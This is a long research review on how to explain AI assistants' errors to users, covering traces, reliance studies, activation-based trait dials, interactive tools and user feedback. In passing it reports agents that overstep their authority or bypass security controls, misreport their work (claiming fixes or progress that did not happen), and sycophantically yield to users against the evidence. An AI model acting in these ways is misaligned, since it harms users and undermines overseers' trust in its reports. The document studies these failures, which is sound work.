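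Users had much more experience with failures that show up in the agent's replies. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent give in to them against the evidence, while only five had seen one bypass a security control. The second figure may be too low, because people can't report a failure they never noticed. The ratings also concern imagined failures, so they are weaker evidence about detection than the experiment with silent defects.

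Users also have trouble recalling failures. Before reading any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure of the relevant kind. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it had experienced it. A feedback form that only asks what went wrong will therefore miss many failures.

As a longer-term fix, users most often proposed changing their instructions. They tended to favour restricting permissions when an agent had overstepped its authority, and checking the work themselves when it had misreported what it did. One participant now reads the record of code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues recommend showing users evidence from the system, such as screenshots, because the agent's report may be part of the failure.

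### What the trace leaves out

A trace is good evidence about causes outside the model. If a tool returned an error or the harness ended the run at its limit, a complete trace shows this. It can also show which command deleted a file, but not why the model wrote that command.

The log contains no activations, so we can't tell from the tool call alone why the sales agent opened last year's file. The model may have confused two similar file names, or it may have favored the first file in the list, and either cause would produce the same call. The agent's message before the call might give a reason, but such messages are no more reliable than other chains of thought.

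AgentScope's check for mismatched actions has the same limit, because a call can fit its stated purpose even if that purpose didn't cause it. DiLLS asks agents to report on their plans and progress, which Sheng and colleagues describe as eliciting "hidden thoughts". These reports are self-explanations, and users should compare them with the log. One participant did this when the agents reported progress after finding the same article again. She concluded that the agents had ignored the findings of earlier plans when assessing their progress.

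A single trace may not show how much the harness contributed to a failure. Huang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 in several harnesses on tasks built from the same starting problems. The model timed out in 46% of runs with one harness and in 12% to 13% with three others. Someone who read only traces from the first harness might well have blamed the model for being slow.

The log can even contain text that the model did not have when it made the mistake. A harness controls what goes into the model's input, and in a long run it may shorten or drop older messages. An instruction that appears in the log at step 1 might be missing from the input at step 25. Telling the user that the agent ignored the instruction would then be wrong, and repeating the instruction more forcefully at the start would not help.

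Developers can avoid this mistake by saving the exact input for every step. They can then treat the suspected step as a single output, remove parts of its input to see which ones change the action, and examine the activations if they have access. Describing activations in sentences takes too much compute for a whole run but is practical for one step. The result is useful only if they have chosen the right step, so it helps to examine two or three candidates.

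## Presenting the explanation to users

After a developer has tested the suspected step and knows why the agent opened last year's file, the shop owner still has to learn the reason from what appears on a screen. The owner probably already has ideas about why such systems fail.

### What people already believe about errors

Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, asked 162 first-year computing students at a Finnish university why language models sometimes produce incorrect or nonsensical text, before their course had covered the subject. Only 13% blamed the training data. Others thought that the model had searched the web badly, had mistranslated from English to Finnish or lacked human intelligence. Such beliefs affect what people try next. For example, someone who suspects a translation fault will switch to English, even if translation isn't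 the cause.

As homework, the students then trained a tiny language model in their web browsers. They chose the texts, watched random characters turn into something like sentences, and wrote about what they saw. Afterwards, 38% blamed the training data, and mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that a search had failed, fell from 37 to 10.

Pope and Tedre describe no comparison group, so some students may have just repeated the obvious lesson of the exercise. Many wrote that the dataset was too small or the training too short. That is true of a model with a few million parameters trained for minutes, but it is a poor guide to most errors by a commercial assistant. The belief about web searches isn't always a misconception, since many assistants do search the web and can use an unreliable page. The students' general ideas clearly changed, but a student who had learned to blame the training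 data would still have missed the effect of the prompt layout in Sandoval's experiment.

People may also think they have received an explanation when they haven't. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses gave a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached the answer. Some got this impression from the steps of a math solution, others from the citations. Three, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea. Many users, then, already treat the justification given with a wrong answer as an explanation of how the model reached it.

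### Prose and source links

Kim and colleagues then tested how such justifications affect reliance. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta that was right half the time. Each answer came with supporting prose, clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer.

| What accompanied Theta's answer | Participants' accuracy when Theta was right | Participants' accuracy when Theta was wrong |
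|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Prose | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Prose and source links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Prose made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases. On these figures, adding prose to the links would raise overall accuracy only if the model were right more than about 57% of the time. Most assistants are probably right more often than that on everyday questions, so a company that looks only at average accuracy has good reason to include the prose. But the prose would hurt the people who most need help, those who receive a wrong answer.

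The links worked even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. This difference may simply reflect careful people clicking more. The sources in the study were real and mostly relevant, which isn't true of every citation in a commercial product.

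Three of the twelve justifications for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, from Theta, gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two-thirds but included population figures that put it nearer to half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the justification was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions. Training a model to write more consistent prose without making its answers more accurate would remove a useful warning sign.

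These results concern reasons for believing an answer, and an account of what caused an error might work differently. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations reduced blind acceptance of wrong advice only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. That condition may also apply to accounts of errors. "An old forum post gave 90 days" meets it if the user can open the post, whereas "The model relied on outdated information" does not because it gives the user no specific source to check.

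### Visible reasoning and highlighted words

Some products let users read the chain of thought. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning and asked people to find them. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed more or trusted more also found fewer errors. This is a correlation, so trust may have made people less watchful, or they may have kept their trust because they missed the error. Either way, visible reasoning gives the least protection to users who already find the wrong answer convincing.

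Drawing the reasoning as a diagram does not clearly help. *ReTrace* (2025) compared the raw text with two diagrams. Participants correctly judged the model's answer in 17 of 18 cases with the text, 16 with a timeline and 17 with a layout of nested blocks. The questions were easy, which left almost no room for improvement. Some participants grew more doubtful when they saw the model repeatedly check itself, but most reported that a clearer view of the reasoning increased their trust. That trust is risky if the reasoning is unfaithful, because a good diagram would make a false account easier to follow.

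Highlighting shows which parts of the input had high attribution scores. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tested highlighting with 18 computer-science undergraduates. Their web application, ELIA, analyzes a small OLMo model in three ways. A heatmap uses color to show how much each input token affected each output token. A three-dimensional map places the prompt near similar kinds of task, and a graph shows internal features like those that Anthropic traced in Claude. A second AI model describes each chart in prose.

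The heatmap got the lowest rating for ease of use, a median of 3 out of 5, and students found it confusing. They gave the map a median of 5 for clarity. The full graph often overwhelmed them, but they liked a tool for exploring small parts of it.

On multiple-choice questions about the charts, novices scored 95%, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the AI-written prose helped close the gap between novices and experts. They may be right, but they describe no version without the prose, and scores this high may only mean that the questions were easy. Participants also frequently relied on the person running the session for context, which a user at home could not do.

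ELIA checks its prose by splitting it into separate claims and comparing each with the data behind the chart. Between 87% and 92% of the claims about heatmaps passed, so the prose mostly matches the chart, but this check doesn't show whether the chart matches the model. For some claims, the AI model that wrote the prose also judges it, and the standard can be low. For a prompt about the capital of France, the prose included the claim that a full stop and the word "The" had a pivotal role in shaping the output. The checker accepted this as plausible because such tokens contribute to grammar and coherence, but it didn't test whether they had played that role in this output.

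Even an accurate highlight can mislead. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people believed that highlighted parts had caused the output when the model did not rely on them. It would be clearer to show users what the model outputs when the software removes the highlighted words.

### Dials for a model's traits

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) gave ordinary users a display based on a model's activations. The display tracks how a chatbot's behaviour drifts during a conversation, for example towards flattery, but doesn't explain why a particular answer was false.

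The display covers six traits of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romantic tone, sophistication and robotic style. For each trait, the researchers had the model answer 40 questions under five pairs of system prompts. Each pair had one instruction to show the trait and one to show its opposite. As in Cox and colleagues' experiment, the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt gives a direction, v, which here points from the opposite towards the trait.

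When a user sends a message, the software records the activation at its last token, a, before the model begins its reply. The trait score is

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

To compute a · v, the software multiplies each number in a by the matching number in v and adds the results. ‖v‖² is the squared length of v. If v were (3, 4) and a were (2, 1), a · v would be 6 + 4 = 10 and ‖v‖² would be 9 + 16 = 25, so the score would be 10/25 = 0.4. The activation would then extend 0.4 of v's length in v's direction. A negative score indicates the opposite trait. The software then rescales the scores, using the highest and lowest values from simulated conversations, so that users can compare traits.

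To check the scores, the researchers wrote system prompts that called for each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The relation between the scores and the requested levels was nearly linear, with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait (1 is a perfect fit).

The experiment had 246 participants, and each took part in two sessions. In each one, they read a chatbot's system prompt, predicted its traits, chatted with it for ten minutes and then rated how it had behaved. Nobody had a display in the first session. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions:

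- 81 people saw only a list of the traits with definitions.
- 85 people saw a circular chart of the trait scores, which the software computed once from the system prompt.
- 80 people saw the same chart updated after every message, with a history of each trait and an alert for the largest change.

The researchers put ratings and scores on a scale from −1 to 1 and measured each person's error as

error = √(average over the six traits of (rating − score)²)

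Someone who was off by 0.5 on every trait would have an error of 0.5. By this measure, talking to the chatbot in the first session made people's judgments slightly worse. The average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for a standard assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a role-playing chatbot.

In the second session, people with either chart made smaller errors than those with only the list, both in their predictions (standardized difference d = −0.49) and in their later ratings (d = −0.36), which the researchers compared with the chatbot's average scores over the conversation. If errors followed a bell curve, a d of −0.36 would mean that the average person with a chart did better than about 64% of people without one. Later ratings were also more accurate with the updating chart than with the fixed one (d = −0.32). The charts helped most with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores changed more from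 one message to the next.

People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the model's behaviour, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, while people with a chart did not. Karny and colleagues think this suggests the charts reduced overconfidence. The evidence is weak, because the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and an increase in one group but not the others doesn't prove that the groups differ.

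A more serious problem is that the correct answers in this experiment were the same scores that the charts displayed, so anyone who copied the chart would do fairly well, whether or not the chart described the chatbot's behaviour. Karny and colleagues reply that people had to combine many readings over a conversation. This is a fair point about the updating chart, but it doesn't show that the readings were right.

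One participant asked for advice on making friends, found the replies kind and gave the chatbot the highest rating for empathy. The chatbot's empathy score had been negative at every turn, so the researchers counted the participant's rating as the largest possible error. But the score may have been wrong, because people usually judge empathy by what someone writes. The sycophancy dial also needs more testing. In simulations with the standard assistant, messages designed to provoke sycophancy raised its score by only 0.06, while messages designed to provoke empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66. Sycophancy is probably the most likely of the six traits to lead to false answers, because a sycophantic model may agree with a user's mistake. Independent ratings of the chatbot's replies would show whether the participants' ratings or the dials were more accurate.

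The same team had tested a fixed chart with people designing their own chatbots. In *Neural Transparency*, Pataranutaporn, Baez and Karny report that users misjudged 11 of the 15 analyzable traits. The chart increased users' trust but did not change how they revised their designs.

A sycophancy dial could still help someone investigate an error. If it rose sharply just before the assistant agreed with a doubtful claim, the user might ask again in a new chat without giving an opinion. None of the six dials would help much with the decimal comparison.

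### Running an experiment on the model

PatchLens lets people without an AI background change a model's activations. It shows a prompt as a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the word the model would be most likely to output if it stopped at that layer. Dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's copies the activation behind it. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". After the user drags in one cell from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model's completion changes to "Paris". This is the same kind of test as replacing the Texas features with California ones.

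Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 people to use PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models work. On a 13-question test, PatchLens users scored 7.44 on average and Transformer Explainer users scored 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference runs from PatchLens users scoring 2.78 points lower to 0.34 points higher, so Transformer Explainer may have taught people more, but the difference could also be due to chance.

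PatchLens encouraged people to experiment. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 who used the guide. PatchLens users also found the work slightly less mentally demanding, with a median rating of 7 out of 10 against 8. But they rated their own understanding higher than their test results on six of the nine learning goals, compared with one for the guide group. Self-ratings and test results are only roughly comparable, but the pattern suggests that running an experiment can make people feel they understand more than they do.

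Beginners also have trouble interpreting a failed experiment. If copying an activation doesn't change the answer, the relevant information may be elsewhere, the prompts may be poorly matched, or the tool may be broken. One participant spent a long time dragging cells and still doubted that it had worked. In an earlier workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, most of those who finished found possible patterns in their own prompts but couldn't tell how widely the patterns applied.

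Participants in the study were not asked to diagnose a wrong answer. A simpler experiment may be enough for that. A shop's AI assistant could offer a button that reruns the refund question without the forum post, and users would see the answer change without having to learn about layers.

### Teaching people where a model fails

A company could teach users in advance which tasks a model often gets wrong, instead of explaining each error afterwards. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023. Their software grouped questions by where GPT-3.5-turbo tended to fail, and a language model described each group. After people had learned the descriptions, they were no better at answering exam questions with the model's help. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why.

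They first checked whether there was anything to teach. A useful pattern has to include many of the model's errors and be a kind of task on which it often fails. They measured these as

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

If a model made 100 errors, 20 of them on decimals, and got 40 other decimal questions right, decimals would have a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 0.5. Stringham and colleagues used 0.5 as their threshold, so a skill qualifies if the model gets at least a third of the questions on it wrong. In a set of school math problems, five skills qualified for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 37.6% of its errors, so there were patterns to teach users. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill qualified, with 11.2% of the errors, so this kind of teaching may become less useful as models improve.

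The descriptions were a more likely cause of the failure. When Stringham and colleagues tested whether software could rediscover the known patterns, the 2023 method scored at most 3.25 out of 5 for how well its descriptions matched them. They found that descriptions scoring 3 often left out key details and could mislead. Showing GPT-4o the errors and asking what they had in common scored higher in several cases, near 4 or above.

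The 2023 study also measured something that teaching might not improve, because a person may correctly expect the model to fail on a statistics question but be unable to answer it alone. Stringham and colleagues therefore measured whether people could predict when the model would fail. They taught the original descriptions to 20 people, and 18 became better at predicting failures.

That result is encouraging but weak. The study had no comparison group, and participants answered the same 20 questions before and after the teaching. The researchers first tried the task with six online workers but trusted only two of them to have understood it, then recruited doctoral students in their field and those students' friends. The teaching raised the accuracy of participants' predictions from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but lowered it from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because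 people applied lessons where they did not fit.

General lessons on how models work, like lessons on specific patterns, have not reliably helped people decide when to accept an answer. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not reduce acceptance of its wrong advice, but did make people ignore more of its right advice. They also cite a study in which students judged a model's responses more accurately after a two-hour workshop.

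### Apologies and stated causes

After an error, many assistants apologize and give a cause in the same message, as ChatGPT did when it apologized for its imaginary radish advice. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) had people compare bare, empathic and explanatory apologies from a chatbot that had stated a false fact, made something up or shown bias. Such comparisons can show which apology people prefer, but not whether the stated cause is true.

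Who makes the correction also affects trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot called Drew gave people false information, which was then corrected by Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot. All three corrections changed people's beliefs equally well, but only Drew's own correction left its credibility intact. Participants saw the admission as a sign of honesty and decided that Drew had made a good-faith mistake because it lacked information.

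It may be reasonable to trust a person more for admitting mistakes, but this is much less reasonable with a chatbot, because developers can train a model to admit mistakes without making it more accurate. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek gave the most self-critical explanations but had the lowest accuracy. A company that wants to keep its users' trust has an incentive to let the chatbot correct itself, even when a link to an outside source would give users better evidence.

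Researchers have studied the effects of giving a cause for a failure more closely with robots, and their findings conflict. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation study in which blaming outside factors restored trust best and admitting a lack of integrity restored it least. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which an apology that accepted blame worked better than a denial. It also reports that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise damages trust more than a simpler apology does. An assistant that can't remember a lesson from one chat to the next should therefore not promise to do better.

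The messages in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) show why we can't use people's trust to judge whether an explanation is good. In one, a robot explains that a smudge on its cameras caused a wrong delivery and that a staff member has cleaned the lens. In another, it says it made no mistake because someone gave it the wrong room information. The researchers class the second message as a denial, but if the room information really was wrong, it is also the true explanation. The first message should reassure people only if someone did clean the lens.

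Users have good reason to trust a system again when the same error has become less likely, or when they know how to avoid it. Replit gave its customers a reason to trust its agent more with their data by separating test and live databases, not by having the agent admit to a catastrophic error. If the cause is known but not fixed, users should trust the system less on similar tasks and about as much as before on others. Karny and colleagues cite research in which even unfaithful explanations increased trust, so companies shouldn't count higher trust as a success. They could instead measure whether users accept the next right answer and reject the next wrong one.

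### Timing, detail and stated uncertainty

A justification shown with an answer can persuade users before they check anything. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the prose, which would at least put the means of checking first. This combines well with the approach in *Show me the evidence* (2026), where the system prompts people to consider the evidence themselves before they decide.

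Users should get an explanation of an error as soon as someone has tested the explanation, and they shouldn't have to ask for it if the error is hard to notice. In a long conversation, the explanation also has to keep up with what the model is doing. One person who was shown Karny and colleagues' fixed chart predicted mild sycophancy and gave the same rating after the chat, although the scores had pointed strongly to honesty on most turns.

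The first screen should show one cause and one thing the user can do about it, with the evidence a click away. ELIA's users struggled when a whole graph appeared at once, and people rated the updating trait chart as less clear than the fixed one, though they consulted the updating chart more often. Joshi's structured report on failed agent runs also put the cause next to a fix. The evidence should help the user check the explanation, so it should be something like a link to the forum post rather than a list of forty influential tokens.

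Explanations should state uncertainty about the cause separately, because an answer can be clearly wrong even when the reason is unclear. Kim and colleagues note that only some ways of expressing uncertainty have helped people rely on models appropriately, so companies should test the wording with users. Results from tests of the cause are probably easier for users to judge than a bare "probably" or a confidence figure made up by the model. For the refund error, the screen could read: "An old forum post probably caused this answer. The assistant gave the wrong refund period in seven of ten tries with the post and never without it." If no test has identified a cause, the screen should state that the cause is unknown and link to the refund policy.

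## How explanations change the feedback users give

A user who learns that an old forum post caused the wrong refund period can ask the shop to delete the post, while a user who doesn't know the cause can only object to the answer. Asking for the deletion seems clearly better, provided the explanation is true and the user knows what to do with it. Some of the best controlled evidence on this comes from EluciDebug, the email sorter with editable word weights, which researchers tested in 2015, years before today's chat assistants.

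### What people do unaided

When a chatbot is visibly wrong, few users say what the error is. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) examined 223 conversations from a public collection and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. In 37 cases the user repeated or rephrased the request, and in 24 the user asked for clarification. Another 13 said only that the answer was wrong, and 9 were positive. Only 18 pointed out an error and added information about it or how to fix it. These proportions are rough because one author did most of the counting and a second reader did not always agree on what was feedback.

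Users sometimes complain that an answer is wrong without saying what is wrong with it. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes messages to ChatGPT such as "thats still wrong". Users of coding agents can sometimes point to a specific problem. In examples from *SWE-chat* (2026), one user told the agent that it had overlooked an available data field, and another sent a screenshot of a feature that was still broken after the agent had reported fixing it.

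For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Participants often began by repeating or rephrasing the request. If that failed, they started a new chat, switched to another model or fixed the work themselves. Several of the inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback. Participants' comments to chatbots were almost entirely about a particular output and hardly ever about how the chatbot had approached the task.

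Some interviewees blamed their own laziness, but others found it hard to put into words why an answer was wrong. Without information about the cause, users have little else to write. Rephrasing can be the right remedy, but users can't know this in advance. It would have worked in Sandoval's experiment, where a different layout removed the decimal error.

Specific complaints help correct a model's output. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that revisions made with users' feedback fixed the targeted problem significantly more often than those made without it.

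Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface designed to help users give better feedback. Users could comment on highlighted passages, undo a step, compare two responses or have the model ask them clarifying questions. An "Explanation" button made the model describe which context it had used, which instructions it had prioritized and how it had interpreted the user's feedback. Twenty people each completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT. They gave feedback more often with FeedbackGPT, and their feedback was better.

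The improvement in feedback can't be credited to the explanations, because all the tools were available at once. One of them checked each message before the user sent it and suggested how to make it clearer, which would improve the feedback even if no one had asked for an explanation. Sharma and colleagues also argue that these explanations are more faithful because the model writes them after its response and can ground them in the final output. But consistency with the output only makes an explanation plausible. When Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of this kind on real mistakes, the explanations did not help readers predict which edits would change the model's behaviour.

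### A mail sorter that users could correct

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, propose that a system should explain each prediction and that the user should correct it by changing the explanation. They call this explanatory debugging. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages into two folders with a simple statistical method called naive Bayes. For each folder, it multiplied the folder's share of the training messages by the probability of each listed word in the message, then chose the folder with the higher result. The probability of a word in a folder was

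(p + F) / (sum of p for all listed words + sum of F for all listed words)

F is how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The starting value p is normally 1, so that a word that has never occurred there doesn't get a probability of zero.

Suppose the system uses ten words, which together occur 90 times in each of the hockey and baseball folders. "Stanley", as in the Stanley Cup, occurs three times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is (1 + 3)/(10 + 90) = 0.04 for hockey and (1 + 0)/(10 + 90) = 0.01 for baseball, so each occurrence favours hockey by 4 to 1. A user who thinks the word should count for more can drag its hockey bar upwards, which raises p. Raising p from 1 to 21 makes the hockey probability 24/120 = 0.2, so the word favours hockey by 20 to 1.

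One panel showed why EluciDebug had chosen a folder, with the most influential words in the largest type and a chart of the folder sizes. Another listed every word the program used and let users add words, remove them or drag their bars. The program then updated its predictions and marked what had changed.

Kulesza and colleagues had 77 people with little or no programming experience test a program that sorts messages into folders. Forty used the full version, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only put messages in the right folder. Everyone started with ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. Accuracy was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of the program's choices for a folder that were right with the share of the folder's messages that it found. A perfect score is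 1.

| Average result | Full version | Version without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sorted by hand | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | Not possible |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.0034 | 0.0016 |
| Final F1 with the short word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1 if the program used every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the program (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with the full version could tell the program that a message was about hockey and also which words should have shown this. Each of their actions improved the program about twice as much as an action by people without it. On average, they removed more than seven of the ten words the program had started with.

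As the fifth row shows, the group without explanations did better when Kulesza and colleagues let the program learn from every word in the sorted messages, because that group had sorted nearly four times as many messages. The editable words seem to have drawn people away from sorting, and three people with the full version sorted no messages. For the same number of actions, however, the group without explanations never did better.

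The measured difference in understanding probably overstates the real one, because people who had used the full version were also given a word panel like the program's during the test, and the others were not. The gap was widest for words with no obvious connection to the topic (6.8 against 2.8 out of 8), which is where a panel would help most. Even with the explanations, people mostly failed to understand that folder size mattered, scoring 1.8 out of 8. Better understanding was only weakly correlated with better sorting (a rank correlation of 0.28).

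The experiment had no group that saw the words but couldn't edit them, and no group that could edit them without an explanation. It is good evidence that the combination helps, but it can't show how much people gained from knowing the cause and how much from being able to edit the words.

### What carries over to a language model

EluciDebug could show its whole list of words because ten words worked about as well as fifty. A language model has billions of parameters and no short list of weights that a user could understand. The table gives the seven principles of explanatory debugging, each with a possible counterpart for the shop's assistant.

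| Principle | In EluciDebug | In a chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Be truthful about the system | Shows the words and folder sizes it computes with | Show a cause that someone has tested |
| Leave out nothing important | Lists every word in use | List the documents and saved instructions; the activations won't fit |
| Don't overwhelm | Starts with ten words | Show one cause first |
| Let users act on the explanation | Bars that users can drag | A switch to exclude a document |
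| Make changes reversible | Unlimited undo | Switch the document back on |
| Always honour feedback | Keeps an edit's influence as training data grows | Possible for an excluded document, but the model may ignore an instruction |
| Show small changes | Arrows for rising and falling confidence | Run the question again and show both answers |

The closest equivalent to EluciDebug's words is the text the model reads, such as the forum post with its ContextCite weight of +5. But that weight is only an estimate of the post's effect, so dragging it down to +2 would have no effect on the language model. A shop employee can only keep the post, remove it or rewrite it.

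Plain language may suit many users better than weights. *Clarify* (2024) presents an interface that lets people without technical training correct a model's misconceptions by describing them in words. The developers use these descriptions to make the model more robust.

### Which explanations draw which feedback

The feedback people give depends heavily on what they are shown. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe several pairings in the studies they reviewed:

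| Explanation | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Important words | Marking words as irrelevant, or changing their weights |
| Influential training examples | Scoring how relevant each example is |
| Features inside a small neural network | Choosing irrelevant features to switch off |
| Attention over a table and a question | Marking where the model should look |

In most of these studies, the researchers chose the form of feedback, so the table shows what feedback people can give when asked, not what they would give spontaneously. In two studies that let people write freely, participants mostly suggested adding or removing words, changing weights and using combinations of features. In one of these, the suggestions drew mainly on common sense and knowledge of English, little of which can be conveyed by a label such as "this is a work email".

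People also concentrated on the few features that differed most from what they expected and ignored the rest. Lay people in particular adjusted weights poorly. This casts some doubt on EluciDebug's bars, although its users could see the effect of each change and undo it. For a chat assistant, asking users a question such as "Should the assistant have used this page?" is probably better than giving them a slider from 0 to 100.

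Rules and keywords were easier to understand than similar training examples. Some people couldn't see why the absence of a word should make a model more certain. Examples can also make a wrong answer look more correct than it is. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), people who saw examples as explanations rated an image classifier's wrong answers as more correct than people who saw none. Users who think an answer is nearly right have less reason to correct it.

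More detail doesn't necessarily help. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite an experiment in which showing people all of a model's internals made them worse at detecting its flaws, probably because they were overloaded with information. They also report that people found it most frustrating to see an explanation without being able to respond to it.

Some users won't correct the model even if they can. *Sibyl* (2021) describes screeners who used a model as an extra check on high-stakes decisions. They had little time and analyzed every case themselves, so they tended to disregard the model when they disagreed with it. An explanation may still have helped them disregard it, but the developers would have learned nothing from the disagreement.

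### The format of a model's reasoning

In *What if you said that differently?*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested how presenting a language model's reasoning in different ways affects users' corrections. GPT-3.5-turbo first read a passage and wrote a rationale, its reasons for an answer to a question. It then answered the question from the rationale alone. A false statement in the rationale could therefore directly cause a wrong answer, and correcting that statement could change the answer. This makes the rationale a better explanation of a wrong answer than an ordinary justification, though it doesn't show why the model wrote the false statement.

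The researchers chose questions that the model got wrong with all five formats and asked people to write feedback on each rationale. Healthcare workers wrote the feedback for the medical questions. The model then used the feedback to revise the rationale and answered again based on the revision.

| Format of the rationale | Right after feedback, general questions | Right after feedback, medical questions |
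|---|---|---|
| Quoted sentences, with pronouns clarified | 30% | 15% |
| Quoted phrases, each with a conclusion drawn from it | 38% | 20% |
| Plan built from a few fixed operations | 39% | 9% |
| Subquestions and answers | 37% | 14% |
| Tree of yes-or-no questions | 38% | 17% |

On the general questions, the four formats that showed some reasoning did about equally well, and bare quotations did worst. On the medical questions, phrases with conclusions did best and the fixed plan did worst. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that medical criticisms need more flexibility than a fixed plan allows. For example, one rationale included the conclusion that vitamin D deficiency plays a role in a joint condition, because patients had low levels. According to the feedback, the study had no control group, so the deficiency might be just as common in healthy people. This point is easy to add to a conclusion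 written in prose, but hard to express as an operation such as "find the relevant sentence".

The format also seems to have affected how specific the feedback was. In the same example, the comments on four formats identified the missing control group as the problem. The comment on the yes-or-no tree described the error as an incorrect inference that led the model down the wrong branch, and mentioned a control group only in the suggested fix. One example can't show how common this is, but it illustrates how a diagram can draw attention to its structure and away from the mistake.

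People found bare quotations the easiest to criticize, probably because missing information is easy to point out. But on the general questions, bare quotations led to the fewest successful repairs. A company that chose a format by asking users which one was easiest to correct could therefore end up with one that leads to fewer successful repairs.

The set-up probably made the feedback better than it would be in everyday use. Participants filled in a form with the location, type and description of each error and a suggested change. They also knew the correct answer and had to steer the model towards it without revealing it. A real user may not know the answer or bother to fill in four fields. Malaviya and colleagues also had no group that gave feedback without seeing a rationale, so their study can compare explanations with one another but can't show that any of them is better than none.

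### Recent actions and surrounding context

A study of robots does include a group without explanations. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed non-experts a simulated robot that was supposed to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter but stopped partway. The participants had to identify the cause and choose a remedy. Each first judged six failures without help, then twelve more with one of these explanations, or with none:

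- The failed action: the robot could not find the object.
- The failed action and its context: it could not find the object because the object was hidden from view.
- The failed action and recent history: it had finished scanning the objects at its location but could not find the one it wanted.
- All three: it had finished scanning but could not find the object because the object was hidden.

People who received all three improved most at identifying causes. The advantage over no explanation was clearest when the fault was inside the robot and nothing in the scene revealed it. Context and history each helped people choose remedies compared with no explanation, but the evidence for this was weaker. With only 13 to 15 people in each group, the study is too small to show that history adds much once people have the context.

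The context also contains most of the answer, since someone who reads that an object is hidden from view only has to recognize that as the cause. Each cause in the study had one matching remedy, so choosing the remedy was easy too. The result is still useful because many error messages, such as "I couldn't complete your sales report," state only the failed action. A message such as "I opened the sales folder and then used last year's file because this year's has a different name" would let the shop owner give the agent the right file name, provided a test had confirmed that reason.

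Das and colleagues then trained a model to write such explanations and tested it with 41 people, who received generated explanations, hand-written ones or none. People with the generated explanations were much better at identifying causes than people with none. Their advantage in choosing remedies fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Das and colleagues conclude that the generated explanations were as effective as the hand-written ones, but the lack of a significant difference between such small groups does not prove they were equally effective.

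### Explanations that users can edit

An editable explanation works best when the system uses the edited text or numbers to produce its next output. EluciDebug does this, and so do some assistants for querying databases. Suppose someone asks how many customers bought something in March, and the assistant writes a query that counts orders. If 50 customers placed 80 orders, it returns 80. A plain-English version of the query, "count the orders placed in March", would let the user see the mistake and change "orders" to "customers with at least one order".

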